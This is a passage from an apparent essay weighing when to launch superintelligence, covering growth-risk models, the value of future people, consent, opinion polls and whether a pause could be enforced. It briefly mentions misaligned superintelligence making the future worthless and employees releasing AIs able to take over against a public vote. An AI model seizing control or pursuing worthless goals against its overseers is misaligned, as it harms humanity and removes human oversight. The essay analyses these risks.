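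They then explain why a safe level might exist. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they will give up more consumption for safety. This is the same diminishing utility that makes Jones's planner cautious. In their model, new technology always adds danger, but a government that responds sensibly eventually spends enough on safety that total risk falls after its initial rise, much as pollution often does when countries grow richer. Growth lowers total risk by shortening the dangerous period and by making people willing to give up consumption to end it.

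Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument is about speeding up all technology together, and superintelligence is only one technology. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, takes their paper as a case against pausing technology, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that promoting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce risk more than changing the overall pace. A country could likewise hold back superintelligence and still grow through better medicine, energy and narrow AI.

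Faster growth can also outpace safety measures that don't speed up with it. In one of their examples, the danger at any moment is proportional to the level of technology divided by the square of the time elapsed, because safeguards improve over time. If technology grows more slowly than in proportion to time, the danger summed over all time is finite and humanity may survive. If it grows faster than that, the sum is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Safety research that takes years, or a treaty that takes a decade to negotiate, could fall behind in this way.

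New technology also brings step risk. Stopping development avoids the risk from the remaining steps, and going faster increases total step risk if hurried steps are more dangerous. Suppose the world has a fixed amount of new technology to develop, the background risk is 0.1% a year, and taking each step twice as fast makes it twice as dangerous. The hazards below are invented for illustration.

| Years taken | Hazard from waiting | Hazard from the steps | Total risk |
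|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 23% |
| 25 | 0.025 | 0.10 | 12% |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 12% |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.0125 | 19% |

Taking 50 years is safest here, and taking ten is riskier than taking 200. Likewise, according to a passage 2PM quotes from the paper's latest version, the safest growth rate can be finite in such cases but stays positive as long as existing technology poses any risk.

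A comment in *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* raises the case closest to superintelligence, in which risk is low today but will peak at a very high level. Stagnation might then be better, because even though it would end in catastrophe if it lasted forever, that could take a very long time. At 0.1% a year, the cumulative risk would take about 290 years to reach 25%. People now alive would also care when a catastrophe happened, and faster growth could bring one into their lifetimes even while making it less likely overall.

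Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that governments respond reasonably well to danger. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study competing companies instead of a single planner. They find that the risk depends partly on the companies' resources and on whether institutions reward speed or safety. Making companies richer always brings AGI forward but can either raise or lower the risk of doom, so wealth doesn't guarantee the caution that the hopeful version of the argument needs.

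### The paradox of doom

Greater fear of extinction may even weaken the motive to prevent it. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) starts from the fact that people discount the future partly because they might not live to see it. For a purely selfish person, the discount rate is roughly the yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes plus the yearly chance of human extinction. People who care about their descendants are less troubled by their own deaths, because children replace the dead. If a family stays the same size, births offset ordinary deaths, and only the risk of extinction remains in the discount rate.

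Such a family becomes more impatient when it learns that extinction is more likely than it thought. If the yearly risk rises from 0.1% to 1%, the value of a benefit 50 years away falls from 95% to 61% of the value of the same benefit today. Long-term projects then look less worthwhile, including those that would prevent extinction. Growiec and Prettner think this helps explain why governments spend so little on preventing pandemics, climate change and AI disasters, although people may also dismiss a risk that has never come true.

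The paradox is stronger for a lasting danger than for a one-time danger. Halving a permanent risk of 0.1% a year extends humanity's expected future from 1,000 years to 2,000, while halving a permanent risk of 1% a year extends it only from 100 to 200. People therefore gain less from the same proportional cut when the risk is larger. A single launch of superintelligence reverses the effect, because halving a 10% risk saves ten times as many expected lives as halving a 1% risk. Someone who becomes more worried about the launch itself should therefore be willing to give up more for safety.

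Fear of other lasting dangers, by contrast, raises the acceptable risk from AI. If people expected a 2% chance of extinction every year from causes that AI would not affect, the effective discount rate in Jones's second model would double to 4%. Ordinary growth would then be worth less, because people would be less likely to live to enjoy it. With *γ* = 2, the highest acceptable risk for infinite consumption would rise from 7.1% to 9.5%.

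## Decide how much future people count

The best launch date for people now alive comes decades before the best date for humanity's survival, because in any year a person is far more likely to die than humanity is to go extinct. The table compares the age-corrected results for people now alive with the results of Binder's formula, *h*/(*h* + *r*), for humanity. The background risk *h* is set at 0.08% a year, as Ord's estimates for pandemics and other new technologies imply. Both rows assume safety improves by 10% a year.

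| What counts | Highest risk at which to launch now | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive | 6.0% | 8.4 years | 14.9 years |
| Humanity's survival | 0.75% | 31 years | 40 years |

The impersonal view still favours launching eventually, because other dangers continue while humanity waits. If safety improves by only 2% a year, the highest acceptable risk rises from 0.75% to 3.8%. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity to take.

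### Astronomical waste

The impersonal case for caution starts from an argument that seems to favour haste. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many possible lives are lost while humanity stays on Earth. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10 trillion stars. If 10 billion people could live around each star, every second of delay in settling them would prevent more than 10 trillion possible lives. If the settlers were minds running on computers, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

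Bostrom concludes that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should care far more about safety than about the speed of technological progress, because galaxies last for billions of years and people today can change the date of settlement only by years or decades. Suppose the future lasts a billion years and each year is equally valuable. Lowering extinction risk by one percentage point is then worth a delay of about ten million years, since the reduction saves 1% of the future's value on average and the delay loses 1%. For people now alive, by contrast, if launching superintelligence carries a 20% risk of extinction, lowering that risk by one point is worth a wait of only about two years at today's death rate.

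In the same paper, Bostrom considers the person-affecting view. If no one alive today will live long enough to benefit from settling space, each person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. He compares this to other great tragedies such as poverty and disease, and says that preventing it would be very important but wouldn't outweigh everything else. But he thinks it rash to put the chance of living that long below 1%. People with such a chance have much more to lose from extinction, but they also have a reason to hurry, because they must stay alive until the benefits arrive. He modeled this trade-off 23 years later.

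Future people count for almost nothing in the person-affecting calculation. Who is born depends on which sperm fertilises which egg, and any large change in the world alters that. If governments delay superintelligence by ten years, couples meet and conceive at different times, and before long almost everyone born is someone who would not have existed without the delay. The delay therefore hasn't made these people better or worse off than they would otherwise have been.

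The ten-million-year figure depends on a long and fairly safe future. If extinction risk stayed at 0.1% a year forever, humanity could expect to last 1,000 years, and one percentage point would justify only about ten years of delay. The impersonal case for a long wait is therefore strongest for people who think humanity will become much safer once it gets through the next century or so.

It also depends on giving later lives the same weight as earlier ones. At a discount rate of 3%, a billion equally good years count for only as much as 33 years now, and reducing risk by one percentage point justifies up to four months of delay. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, rejects this kind of discounting. He notes that people may be impatient for their own benefits, but experiments find them roughly indifferent to when benefits reach others. Someone can therefore be impatient about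 their own life and consistently refuse to discount other people's.

### Bringing all progress forward

Ord shows that reaching a better world sooner usually adds little to the total value of the future, which limits how much delay matters on the impersonal view. He represents humanity's future as a curve whose height at each year is that year's value, so the area under the curve is the total value. Advancing all progress by a year moves the curve one year to the left.

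The value of speeding up progress by a year depends on what ends humanity. If the end comes at a fixed date, for example when the sun burns out, humanity skips a year at today's quality and gains one at the final quality. If the end comes from something humanity invents, faster progress also brings the end forward, and humanity loses a year at today's quality. If *v*₀ is the value of the present year and *v*ₑ is the value of the last one, the change is *v*ₑ − *v*₀ in the first case and −*v*₀ in the second.

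Suppose the present year is worth 1, later years are worth 10 on average, the final year is also worth 10, and humanity lasts a million years. Reaching each later stage a year early gains 9 if the date of humanity's end is fixed, and loses 1 if the end also comes a year earlier. Improving the chance of survival enough to raise the value of the whole future by a thousandth gains 10,000. Only the gain from better survival odds grows with the length of the future. Ord finds that for a million-year future, a one-year advance is worth roughly as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival, and he thinks the improvement in survival would be much easier to achieve.

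This also limits what we can conclude from the long record of improving welfare. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord points out that historians can show that progress has made lives better, but not whether it has also brought humanity's end nearer. He calls himself an advocate of progress and doesn't conclude that it is bad. Stagnation could be worse, and some kinds of progress, such as better institutions, may make the future longer. An aligned superintelligence might also do so by reducing other existential risks, and Binder's formula already includes that benefit.

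### If AIs replaced humanity

Bostrom's argument treats extinction as the loss of the whole future. That would be true if an asteroid destroyed all complex life, but an AI that killed everyone would still exist afterwards. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, therefore argues in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026) that Bostrom's argument doesn't apply. Barnett wants faster AI development because he expects it to bring better medicine and greater prosperity to billions of people alive today. He grants that it would be an absolute disaster for those people if AIs replaced humanity. But intelligence that began on Earth could still spread across the universe, so he considers the disaster limited to one generation rather than astronomical in scale.

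If the AIs had lives as good as human ones, a strict utilitarian, who wants the most wellbeing regardless of whose it is, would have little reason to object to the exchange beyond the harm to those who died. The clearest remaining trade-off would be between the risk people now alive would take and the years they might gain. Bostrom's 2026 models cover this trade-off, although he deliberately leaves out the moral status of digital minds.

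Barnett's argument works only if the AIs' future would be almost exactly as valuable as the human one, or more valuable. If it were worth 90% as much, extinction would lose a tenth of the value of a billion-year future, or the equivalent of 100 million years. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would still be worth a million years of delay. Even if the AIs' future were worth 99.9% as much, the same reduction would be worth 10,000 years.

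There are good reasons to doubt that the two would be so close. Nobody knows whether AIs have experiences. Many philosophers think a mind depends on how a system processes information, not on what it is made of. If they are right, an AI could have experiences, but not every capable AI necessarily does. An AI could also have experiences and still pursue something worthless, such as filling galaxies with copies of a machine that enjoys nothing. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* adds that a misaligned superintelligence could make the future nearly worthless and still keep some humans alive, much as people conserve pandas. Whether humans go extinct is therefore a poor measure of how badly things could go.

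Someone who agrees with Barnett can answer that AIs might equally turn out happier or wiser than people, so nobody knows which future would be better. This is a fair answer to anyone who assumes that humans are best, but it is a weak reason to hurry. People can still create happy and wise AIs later, once they know how to tell whether an AI is either, as long as they don't go extinct first. On the impersonal view, spending 30 years to find out matters very little if the future lasts a billion years. The exception is a delay that makes people much less likely ever to create such minds, for example because a temporary ban becomes permanent.

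People may also care about humanity's survival for its own sake. Much of this concern looks more like attachment to a family, a language or a city than like speciesism, the prejudice in favour of one's own species that critics call it. Someone can want their grandchildren to inherit the world without thinking that other minds matter less. Few people are impartial utilitarians, who can count this attachment as a reason only through its effect on people's wellbeing.

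### Hendrycks on welcoming replacement

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks some people in the AI industry have already accepted that AIs will replace humans. *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026) distinguishes accelerationists, who welcome AI successors because they would be fitter or more intelligent, from utilitarians, who might risk human extinction for an enormous number of happy AIs. He considers the utilitarians more dangerous because they have more influence in AI companies and sound kinder. In his example, the public votes to keep humans in control, but utilitarian employees believe AIs would create more wellbeing, so they release AIs that can take over.

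Hendrycks has little evidence for how many people think this way. He relies on an estimate by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because AIs would be morally superior, and another 5% because AIs would be fitter to survive. Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the prominent people he names want extinction. He also objects that a small group shouldn't gamble with everyone's future. This objection is about consent and holds whatever the group believes about future people.

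The essay's main objection to utilitarianism is that the theory leads to a conclusion nearly everyone hates. That is some evidence against the theory, but impartial reasoning has also led to other conclusions people hated, including that they should free their slaves. Not all utilitarians favour haste. Those who expect that AI successors would not have lives worth living have the strongest reason of anyone to wait.

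Hendrycks proposes replacing utilitarianism with "Eigenism", on which each person should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. This explains why parents put their own children first and why people need not step aside for machines. It could also excuse favouring one's own race or nation, so it needs some limit on which connections count. When choosing a launch date, it would presumably give the most weight to people alive now, somewhat less to their grandchildren, and almost none to people a million years from now. The result would lie between the two rows of the table that opens this section, probably nearer the first.

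### Would earlier generations have gambled?

One reader of Bostrom's 2026 paper objected that, by the same calculation, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Suppose that in 1800, when people could expect perhaps 30 more years on average, someone had built a machine that had a one-in-forty chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and would otherwise kill everyone. Using it would have given people an average of 35 years instead of 30. If they considered only two options, using it or never using it, they should have switched it on, even though this would almost certainly have prevented everyone born since from existing.

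Nobody in 1800 had such a machine. Alchemists' elixirs offered no real chance of long life and didn't endanger the species, so the calculation would not have led earlier generations to destroy themselves. A gamble this large also can't happen twice, because people stop dying of old age if it succeeds and humanity is gone if it fails.

The objection is stronger for smaller gambles, because they can recur. At today's death rate, people now alive lose about 0.7% of the life they could expect with each year of delay, so they should accept up to about 0.7 percentage points of extra extinction risk to avoid a year's delay. If people faced that choice with some new technology every year for a century, and always took the risk, humanity's chance of surviving the century would be about 50%, even though each decision was reasonable for the people who made it.

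Someone who holds the person-affecting view can accept all this and reply that people who are never born are not victims. The same reasoning implies that there are no unborn victims in a world where everyone becomes infertile but otherwise lives happily to the end. Most people would call that a catastrophe, even if machines looked after the last generation well. The objection therefore shows that the person-affecting view is inadequate as a complete guide to policy, but it doesn't prove that the interests of the living should count for less than Bostrom's models imply.

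Bostrom doesn't offer the person-affecting view as a complete guide. He opened the online version of his paper by saying that his numbers leave out important factors. When answering an objection to the view, he replied that it may be one component of a more plausible ethics and is worth working out on its own. He added that governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to serving all possible future people. They spend far more on present comforts than on preventing climate change, often leave large debts to their successors, and care rather little even about living foreigners.

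This is true, but it describes how governments behave, not how they should. It is also more consistent with giving future people a little weight than with giving them none, since governments do plan for nuclear waste that will stay dangerous for centuries. Public opinion is similarly mixed. In 2019 the psychologist Stefan Schubert and colleagues asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Fewer than a quarter thought the difference between the last two was greater than the difference between the first two. When the researchers told people that survivors would go on to have a very long and good future, about three-quarters did.

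### Giving both views some weight

Giving even a small weight to future people can reverse the conclusion reached by counting only people now alive. Suppose the risk from launching today is 5% and falls by a tenth each year. Launching now is then best for people now alive, because waiting a year would shorten their average remaining life by about two years, from 1,330 to 1,328. But waiting would also lower the risk by half a percentage point.

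Suppose that humanity, if it survives, keeps roughly its present population for a million years, the lifespan of a typical species. Future people would then live about a million years for each person now alive, so half a percentage point of extinction risk is an expected loss of 5,000 of those years. Waiting is better if a year of a future person's life counts for more than 2/5,000, or 0.04%, of a year of a present person's. If the future lasted only 1,000 years, it would have to count for more than 40%. These thresholds rise to about 0.047% and 47% if we include the 0.08% risk that something else destroys humanity during the year's wait.

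Giving future people more weight moves the launch date steadily towards the impersonal result. In the next table, a combined weight of one means that all future people together count as much as 1,400 years of life for everyone now alive. The calculation is new and uses the rising death rate for people now alive, 10% safety progress, and a 0.08% yearly risk to future people from other causes.

| Combined weight of future people | Weight on each future year, if humanity lasts a million years | Highest risk at which to launch now | Wait if risk starts at 20% |
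|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.0% | 8.4 years |
| One-tenth | 0.014% | 5.6% | 9 years |
| One | 0.14% | 3.5% | 13 years |
| Ten | 1.4% | 1.3% | 23 years |
| No limit | – | 0.75% | 31 years |

The tiny weights in the second column depend on multiplying by the number of future lives. Many people care about humanity's survival as a single thing, and don't care a thousand times more if the future is a thousand times longer. For them to prefer the wait in the example with a 5% risk, an extra half a percentage point in humanity's chance of survival would have to be worth two years of their own life. Humanity's survival would then have to matter as much to them as 400 years of their life, more than a quarter of the 1,400 years they hope to gain. Many parents might agree to that, but it is a substantial commitment.

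Someone unsure which view is right could weight future years by their confidence in the impersonal view. A person who is 99% sure of the person-affecting view would then give each future year a weight of 1%. With a million-year future and a 20% starting risk, they should wait about 21 years, more than twice as long as if they ignored the impersonal view. With a billion-year future, the impersonal view would determine the decision completely, even though they almost entirely reject it. Many people see this as a fault in the method, because any theory can dominate the decision if the stakes it implies are high enough.

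Bostrom's reply mentions another method, a "moral parliament", in which each ethical view gets delegates in proportion to how likely a person thinks it is to be true, and the delegates bargain. With 99 delegates for people now alive and one for humanity's survival, the wait would probably stay close to 8.4 years. With equal numbers, they might settle on about 15 or 20 years. Bargaining also lets each side give up what it values least. Delegates for humanity's survival lose almost nothing by waiting ten more years, so they could offer to pay for ageing research and better hospitals during the wait in return for a later launch.

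## Decide who may accept the risk for everyone

Adding up everyone's interests correctly doesn't give anyone the right to act on the result. A surgeon who is sure that an operation would help still needs the patient's consent. If a company launched a superintelligence, about 8.2 billion people who haven't been asked would face the risk, and none of them could refuse.

### Consent from everyone or from a majority

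Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a family in a taxi that has just reached a rising drawbridge. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. The family refuses. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding whether to release a new model. The model might do far more good than saving five minutes, but billions of lives are at stake instead of four, nobody knows the probability of disaster, and the driver at least asked the people he would put at risk. Someone on Bostrom's side could add a dying passenger and a hospital across the bridge, and the family might then agree to the jump, but the driver would still need their consent.

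Häggström doesn't think the rules of medical consent can work for a whole society. If everyone affected had a veto, a single refusal would stop a project, and nobody could ever build a railway or a power grid. Without vetoes, some people bear a risk they haven't agreed to. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Häggström cites, thinks it is wrong to call that informed consent, because people can't opt out.

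Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters understand it. No country has held such an election. He thinks companies need this consent even if nothing goes wrong, because superintelligence would transform work and the rest of society. In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, he says companies should have the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He complains that Bostrom does not discuss consent in his paper and calls the omission elitist.

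The world has no way to hold such a vote. Americans are about 4% of humanity, and India and China together have more than a third, so even a perfectly informed American election would fall far short of Häggström's standard. The nearest practical substitute is probably a treaty among governments that together govern most of humanity, though many of them are not freely elected.

Voters would also need to know how much risk they were accepting in total. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction in exchange for continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving 34 releases would be about 50%.

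### Deaths that nobody agreed to

Delay also harms people who haven't consented to it. A 75-year-old with cancer who would gladly accept the risk of building superintelligence can't take that risk alone. A rule that requires everyone's consent would therefore forbid banning superintelligence as well as launching it.

Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further and argues that extinction only changes the timing of deaths that were coming anyway. He points out that a rule against imposing any risk would forbid ordinary activities such as driving to work, which endangers others without their consent. Häggström agrees that some risks are too small to matter, so the two disagree about how much risk is acceptable. But driving is a poor precedent for a large gamble, because drivers face roughly the danger they impose on others, each trip is very unlikely to kill anyone, and voters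 can lower the speed limit.

Many people also think it is worse to kill someone than to let them die. This distinction doesn't fully excuse a ban, because a government that bans superintelligence stops other people from attempting a rescue. But if a government stopped a doctor from giving a dying patient a drug that might poison the whole town's water, few people would say that the government killed the patient. The patient can accept the drug's risks only for themselves.

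A delay is also easier to reverse than a launch. Voters who regret a ban can lift it, though too late for anyone who has died in the meantime. This is a good reason to wait while people decide, but a weaker reason to wait indefinitely. Even a year spent asking the public could mean up to 62 million more deaths, about as many as a 0.75% risk of extinction would cause on average. People who think the risk is much higher than that can hardly object that a year's wait would lose too many lives.

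Yudkowsky and Soares add that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families and countrymen in severe danger for a possible cure. Nobody has asked the families either. So people who demand speed on behalf of the dying and people who demand delay are both guessing at what the dying want.

Some dying people would surely refuse the risk for the sake of their grandchildren. Bostrom agrees but replies that young people also love their parents and grandparents and may want an earlier launch for their sake. He thinks the two effects roughly cancel out. Häggström objects that this counts only affection between people now alive, whereas many people, himself included, also care about future generations.

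### The old, the sick and the poor

If each person considered only their own prospects, people would want different launch dates. The old and the sick may not live to see a later, safer launch. People whose lives are poor or miserable have less to lose from a disaster and more to gain from a success. Bostrom argues that prioritarians, who think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone badly off, should want an earlier launch than his main models recommend.

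The age-corrected formula can be used to estimate the size of this effect. Suppose the frailest tenth of the world's population has a 5% chance of dying within a year and everyone else has a 0.28% chance, which matches the true average of 0.75%. Suppose also that safety improves by 10% a year and that everyone who survives to a successful launch gains the same long life.

| Whose interests count | Highest risk at which to launch now |
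|---|---|
| Everyone's equally | 6.0% |
| Everyone's, but those of the frail tenth count double | 9.1% |
| Everyone's, but those of the frail tenth count triple | 11.6% |
| Only those of the other nine-tenths | 1.9% |

A majority vote could produce a more cautious result than any of the first three rows. Suppose voters think only of themselves, and the typical voter is about 40 with a 0.3% chance of dying within the year. That voter would accept a launch now only if the risk were below about 2.1%. At a risk of 4%, most people would vote to wait, even though launching now would give people more years on average. A vote counts everyone equally, however much they have at stake, so Häggström's standard gives the frail less influence than a simple average does, and much less than prioritarians would give them.

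Bostrom argues that poor people can still expect to die sooner on average than rich people, even though poor countries have younger populations. The age difference narrows the gap in remaining life expectancy between rich and poor countries but doesn't close it, so it doesn't show that poor people should prefer to wait.

However, poor people benefit from an early launch only if the cures reach them, and Covid vaccines reached poor countries late. Bostrom does not address which countries would gain most. Giving priority to the worst off is also a better reason to provide them with money, clinics and existing medicines than to attempt a dangerous launch. This reply is weaker for old people, because no government can cure ageing.

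### Whether seventy years are enough

Bostrom imagines a ten-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die of a genetic disease at 30, and a single dose of medicine that would let one of them live to 50. He thinks the ten-year-old has no stronger claim to it merely for having lived fewer years so far. He uses the case to test the view that the old are lucky because they have already had long lives.

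Bostrom finds it more plausible to compare the total length of people's lives. In rich countries, if medicine keeps improving, people now around 80 will have the shortest lives on average, because children can expect decades of medical progress and centenarians have already lived longer than most children will. For rich countries, this measure therefore still favours an earlier launch, but the effect is unclear in poor countries, where many small children die.

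The "full cup" view leads to a much later launch. On this view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond 70 adds little, like pouring water into a full cup, so most of the 1,400 years in Bostrom's model have little value. The young have the most to lose from a failed launch because they might never reach 70, while the old have little at stake either way.

Suppose a 30-year-old can expect to live 37 of the 40 years before turning 70, and a successful launch would raise that to about 39.4, using Bostrom's low death rate. If only those years matter, the highest risk worth taking to launch now instead of never is 1 − 37/39.4, or about 6%, down from 97% in his first model. If superintelligence also made life twice as good, the limit would rise to about 53%, so someone who holds the full-cup view could still accept a large risk for a better life.

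Bostrom thinks the view confuses age with what now comes with it, such as illness, loneliness and the loss of independence. People who regained their youth and kept their friends would have no reason to stop valuing life at 70. He also returns to the study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, most of whom would give up very little of their remaining time to live in better health. The people who make medical decisions for such patients underestimated how much they valued that time. A year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up even less.

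This is a good answer to the claim that later years are worth little to the people who live them, but it doesn't address the separate claim that everyone should get a fair share of life before anyone gets more. Even if an 80-year-old's next year is well worth having, a 20-year-old may have the stronger claim to be saved first. Bostrom distinguishes this "fair innings" view from the full cup and notes that the fair share would presumably grow if people normally lived to 500. Until they do, the fair innings view is a reason to protect the young from a risky launch.

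### Killing 97% so that 3% can live

Averages can also hide how people come by their gains. In a footnote, Bostrom says that the catastrophe probability can stand more generally for the expected fraction of humanity that a launch kills. One reader of the online version used this to construct an objection. Compare two deals:

1. A launch has a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years.

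2. A launch is certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% 1,400 years.

Both deals give people an average of 42 more years, slightly more than the 40 they would have without a launch. Under the launch-or-never model, the deals are therefore equally good, and either is better than no launch. But the second deal kills almost eight billion people to benefit about 246 million, and nearly everyone would find it monstrous. The reader adds that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first deal is worse, because the survivors of the second could rebuild. So people who reject the second deal should reject the first too.

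The same comparison applies to smaller risks. In the model with realistic death rates, the highest acceptable risk for an immediate launch was 6%. The equivalent second deal would kill about 490 million people with certainty.

Bostrom replied that the simple model leaves out factors such as the declining value of extra years. He also said that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technological progress continue, even if the outcomes are equally good. Choosing survivors at random would give everyone an equal chance but lead to very unequal outcomes, which matter to some egalitarians.

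These replies explain why someone might think the second deal is worse. They defend the first less well, because people who launched a machine they expected to kill everyone would be doing much more than letting progress continue. The declining value of extra years isn't a reason to treat the deals differently either. If victims are chosen at random, each person has a 97% chance of dying in both deals, so someone who rejects one for their own sake should reject the other.

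The objection shows that a higher average life expectancy isn't enough to justify imposing a large risk of death. It doesn't rule out averaging in every case. Governments recommend vaccines that save many lives even when they expect rare side effects to kill a very small number of people. But a vaccine protects nearly everyone who takes it, and people can usually decline it. If all eight billion people understood the first deal and chose it freely, it would look reckless but no longer like mass murder. Bostrom's calculation doesn't account for whether they choose it.

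### What people say they want

Polls are the best available evidence of what people would agree to, though most of the detailed ones cover only Americans. AP-NORC, a polling centre, surveyed 2,140 adults in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans) and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Another 27% thought the pace was about right, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). About 80% said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting innovation.

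Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. 30% said AI companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% said they should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also finds that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it, and are optimistic about the scientific advances it could bring.

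Few Americans want AI companies to make the decision. Quinnipiac found that 74% have little or no trust in the companies' leaders. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against dangerous AI, asked who should determine the development of superhuman AI. AI companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. But in the AP-NORC poll, 39% said that neither major party could be trusted to handle AI well.

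In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute also published the Statement on Superintelligence, which Hinton and many other scientists and public figures signed. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. Waiting would be the default, and people who want to build superintelligence would have to win support for it. The statement doesn't define "strong" or specify which public has to agree. Americans, at least, don't seem to have agreed so far. In the institute's own survey, just under two-thirds of them wanted an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe.

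These answers depend on what the pollsters asked. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) found that 67% of Americans favoured a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place. Verasight told respondents that some experts had proposed the pause, but didn't mention any experts who opposed it or anything people might lose. Other polls mention slower progress as the only downside. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and Gallup found that 80% would keep safety rules even if they did so. Respondents who hear "slower development" may think of chatbots and not consider that it could also delay a cure for a parent's dementia.

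People may also want AI to slow down for reasons other than the risk of extinction. Ortutay and Sanders quote a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota who worries most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. Someone who wants a temporary pause could mean six months or 30 years. The polls are strong evidence that Americans would oppose launching at full speed, but they can't show whether people support Bostrom's short pause or Yudkowsky and Soares's open-ended ban.

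Pollsters don't seem to have asked people directly how much extinction risk they would accept for cures or a much longer life. Decker believes that people alive today would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Häggström thinks most would find the question absurd. Neither offers data. They may both be right if people would accept a tiny risk but not a large one.

Health economists already use a method called the standard gamble for this kind of question. They ask patients what risk of immediate death they would accept for a treatment that would otherwise restore them to full health. A pollster could describe a launch that would probably end ageing but might kill everyone, vary the risk from 0.1% to 50%, and offer the alternative of a safer launch in five or 20 years. The answers of the old and the seriously ill would be especially useful, but an ordinary poll reaches too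 few of them. If they made up a tenth of a sample the size of AP-NORC's, the margin of error for that group would be about nine percentage points.

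## Check whether a delay would work in practice

Bostrom's models assume that one person can choose the launch date, but in practice companies and governments with different aims would have to start, enforce and end a delay, even if most people agreed to one. Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or just a campaign for one, could do harm. Several involve work moving to less careful developers, computing power building up for a sudden rush later, a pause that never ends, or oppressive enforcement. The rest include political failures, such as a backlash from AI companies. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, discusses possible remedies in an essay on restraining AI development.

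### Work moves to less careful developers

If some developers stop, others may carry on in secret or in countries with weaker rules. A pause with an exemption for national security could also move work from companies to the military. Bostrom expects military developers would be more interested in destructive uses, less subject to democratic oversight and perhaps less competent at alignment research.

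The obvious remedy is a pause covering everyone who could build a dangerous system, including armed forces. This is more feasible than it sounds because the most advanced AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips, and a few companies such as ASML and TSMC dominate their production. Governments can track chips and inspect large data centres. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending AI for at least a few years.

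Better algorithms make longer pauses much harder to enforce. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in about 27 months (8 × log₂(10)), and one with a hundredth would take about 53. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. Even so, limits on computing power would have to get stricter over time.

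Countries may have less reason to cheat on a delay than the common description of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma implies. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by rushing whatever the other does. Carlsmith gives an example in which extinction risk is 50% if your country rushes and wins, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is rushing, your country does better to rush too. But if the rival is waiting, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and winning may not be worth that. Each side's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do, and a country that assumes its rival will cheat may bring about the race it fears. This reason to wait depends on both governments believing in the danger, because a leader who thinks the risk is tiny will rush anyway.

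### Computing power piles up

Chip factories can keep running during a pause, and programmers can keep finding better algorithms. When the pause ends, developers could advance much faster than if they had never stopped, and society would have had no chance to adapt to the systems in between. In Bostrom's extreme case, the pause lasts until people can run a superintelligence on ordinary consumer hardware, by which point nobody can control it.

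To avoid a single pause followed by an unrestricted race, Carlsmith prefers safety standards that developers must meet again at each new level of capability. That works only while the agreement lasts, because the spare chips would still be there if it collapsed. The AI Futures Project therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction" in its plan for an international agreement, so that a country that broke the deal would expect to lose its computing power. Governments could instead limit chip production, but people would then also have fewer chips for running existing AI.

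### The pause becomes permanent

A frontrunner that stops voluntarily will probably start again when a competitor catches up. A tightly enforced worldwide ban wouldn't end this way, because no competitor could continue development. Bostrom also thinks a pause is more likely to become permanent if it results from a political movement that stigmatises superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons.

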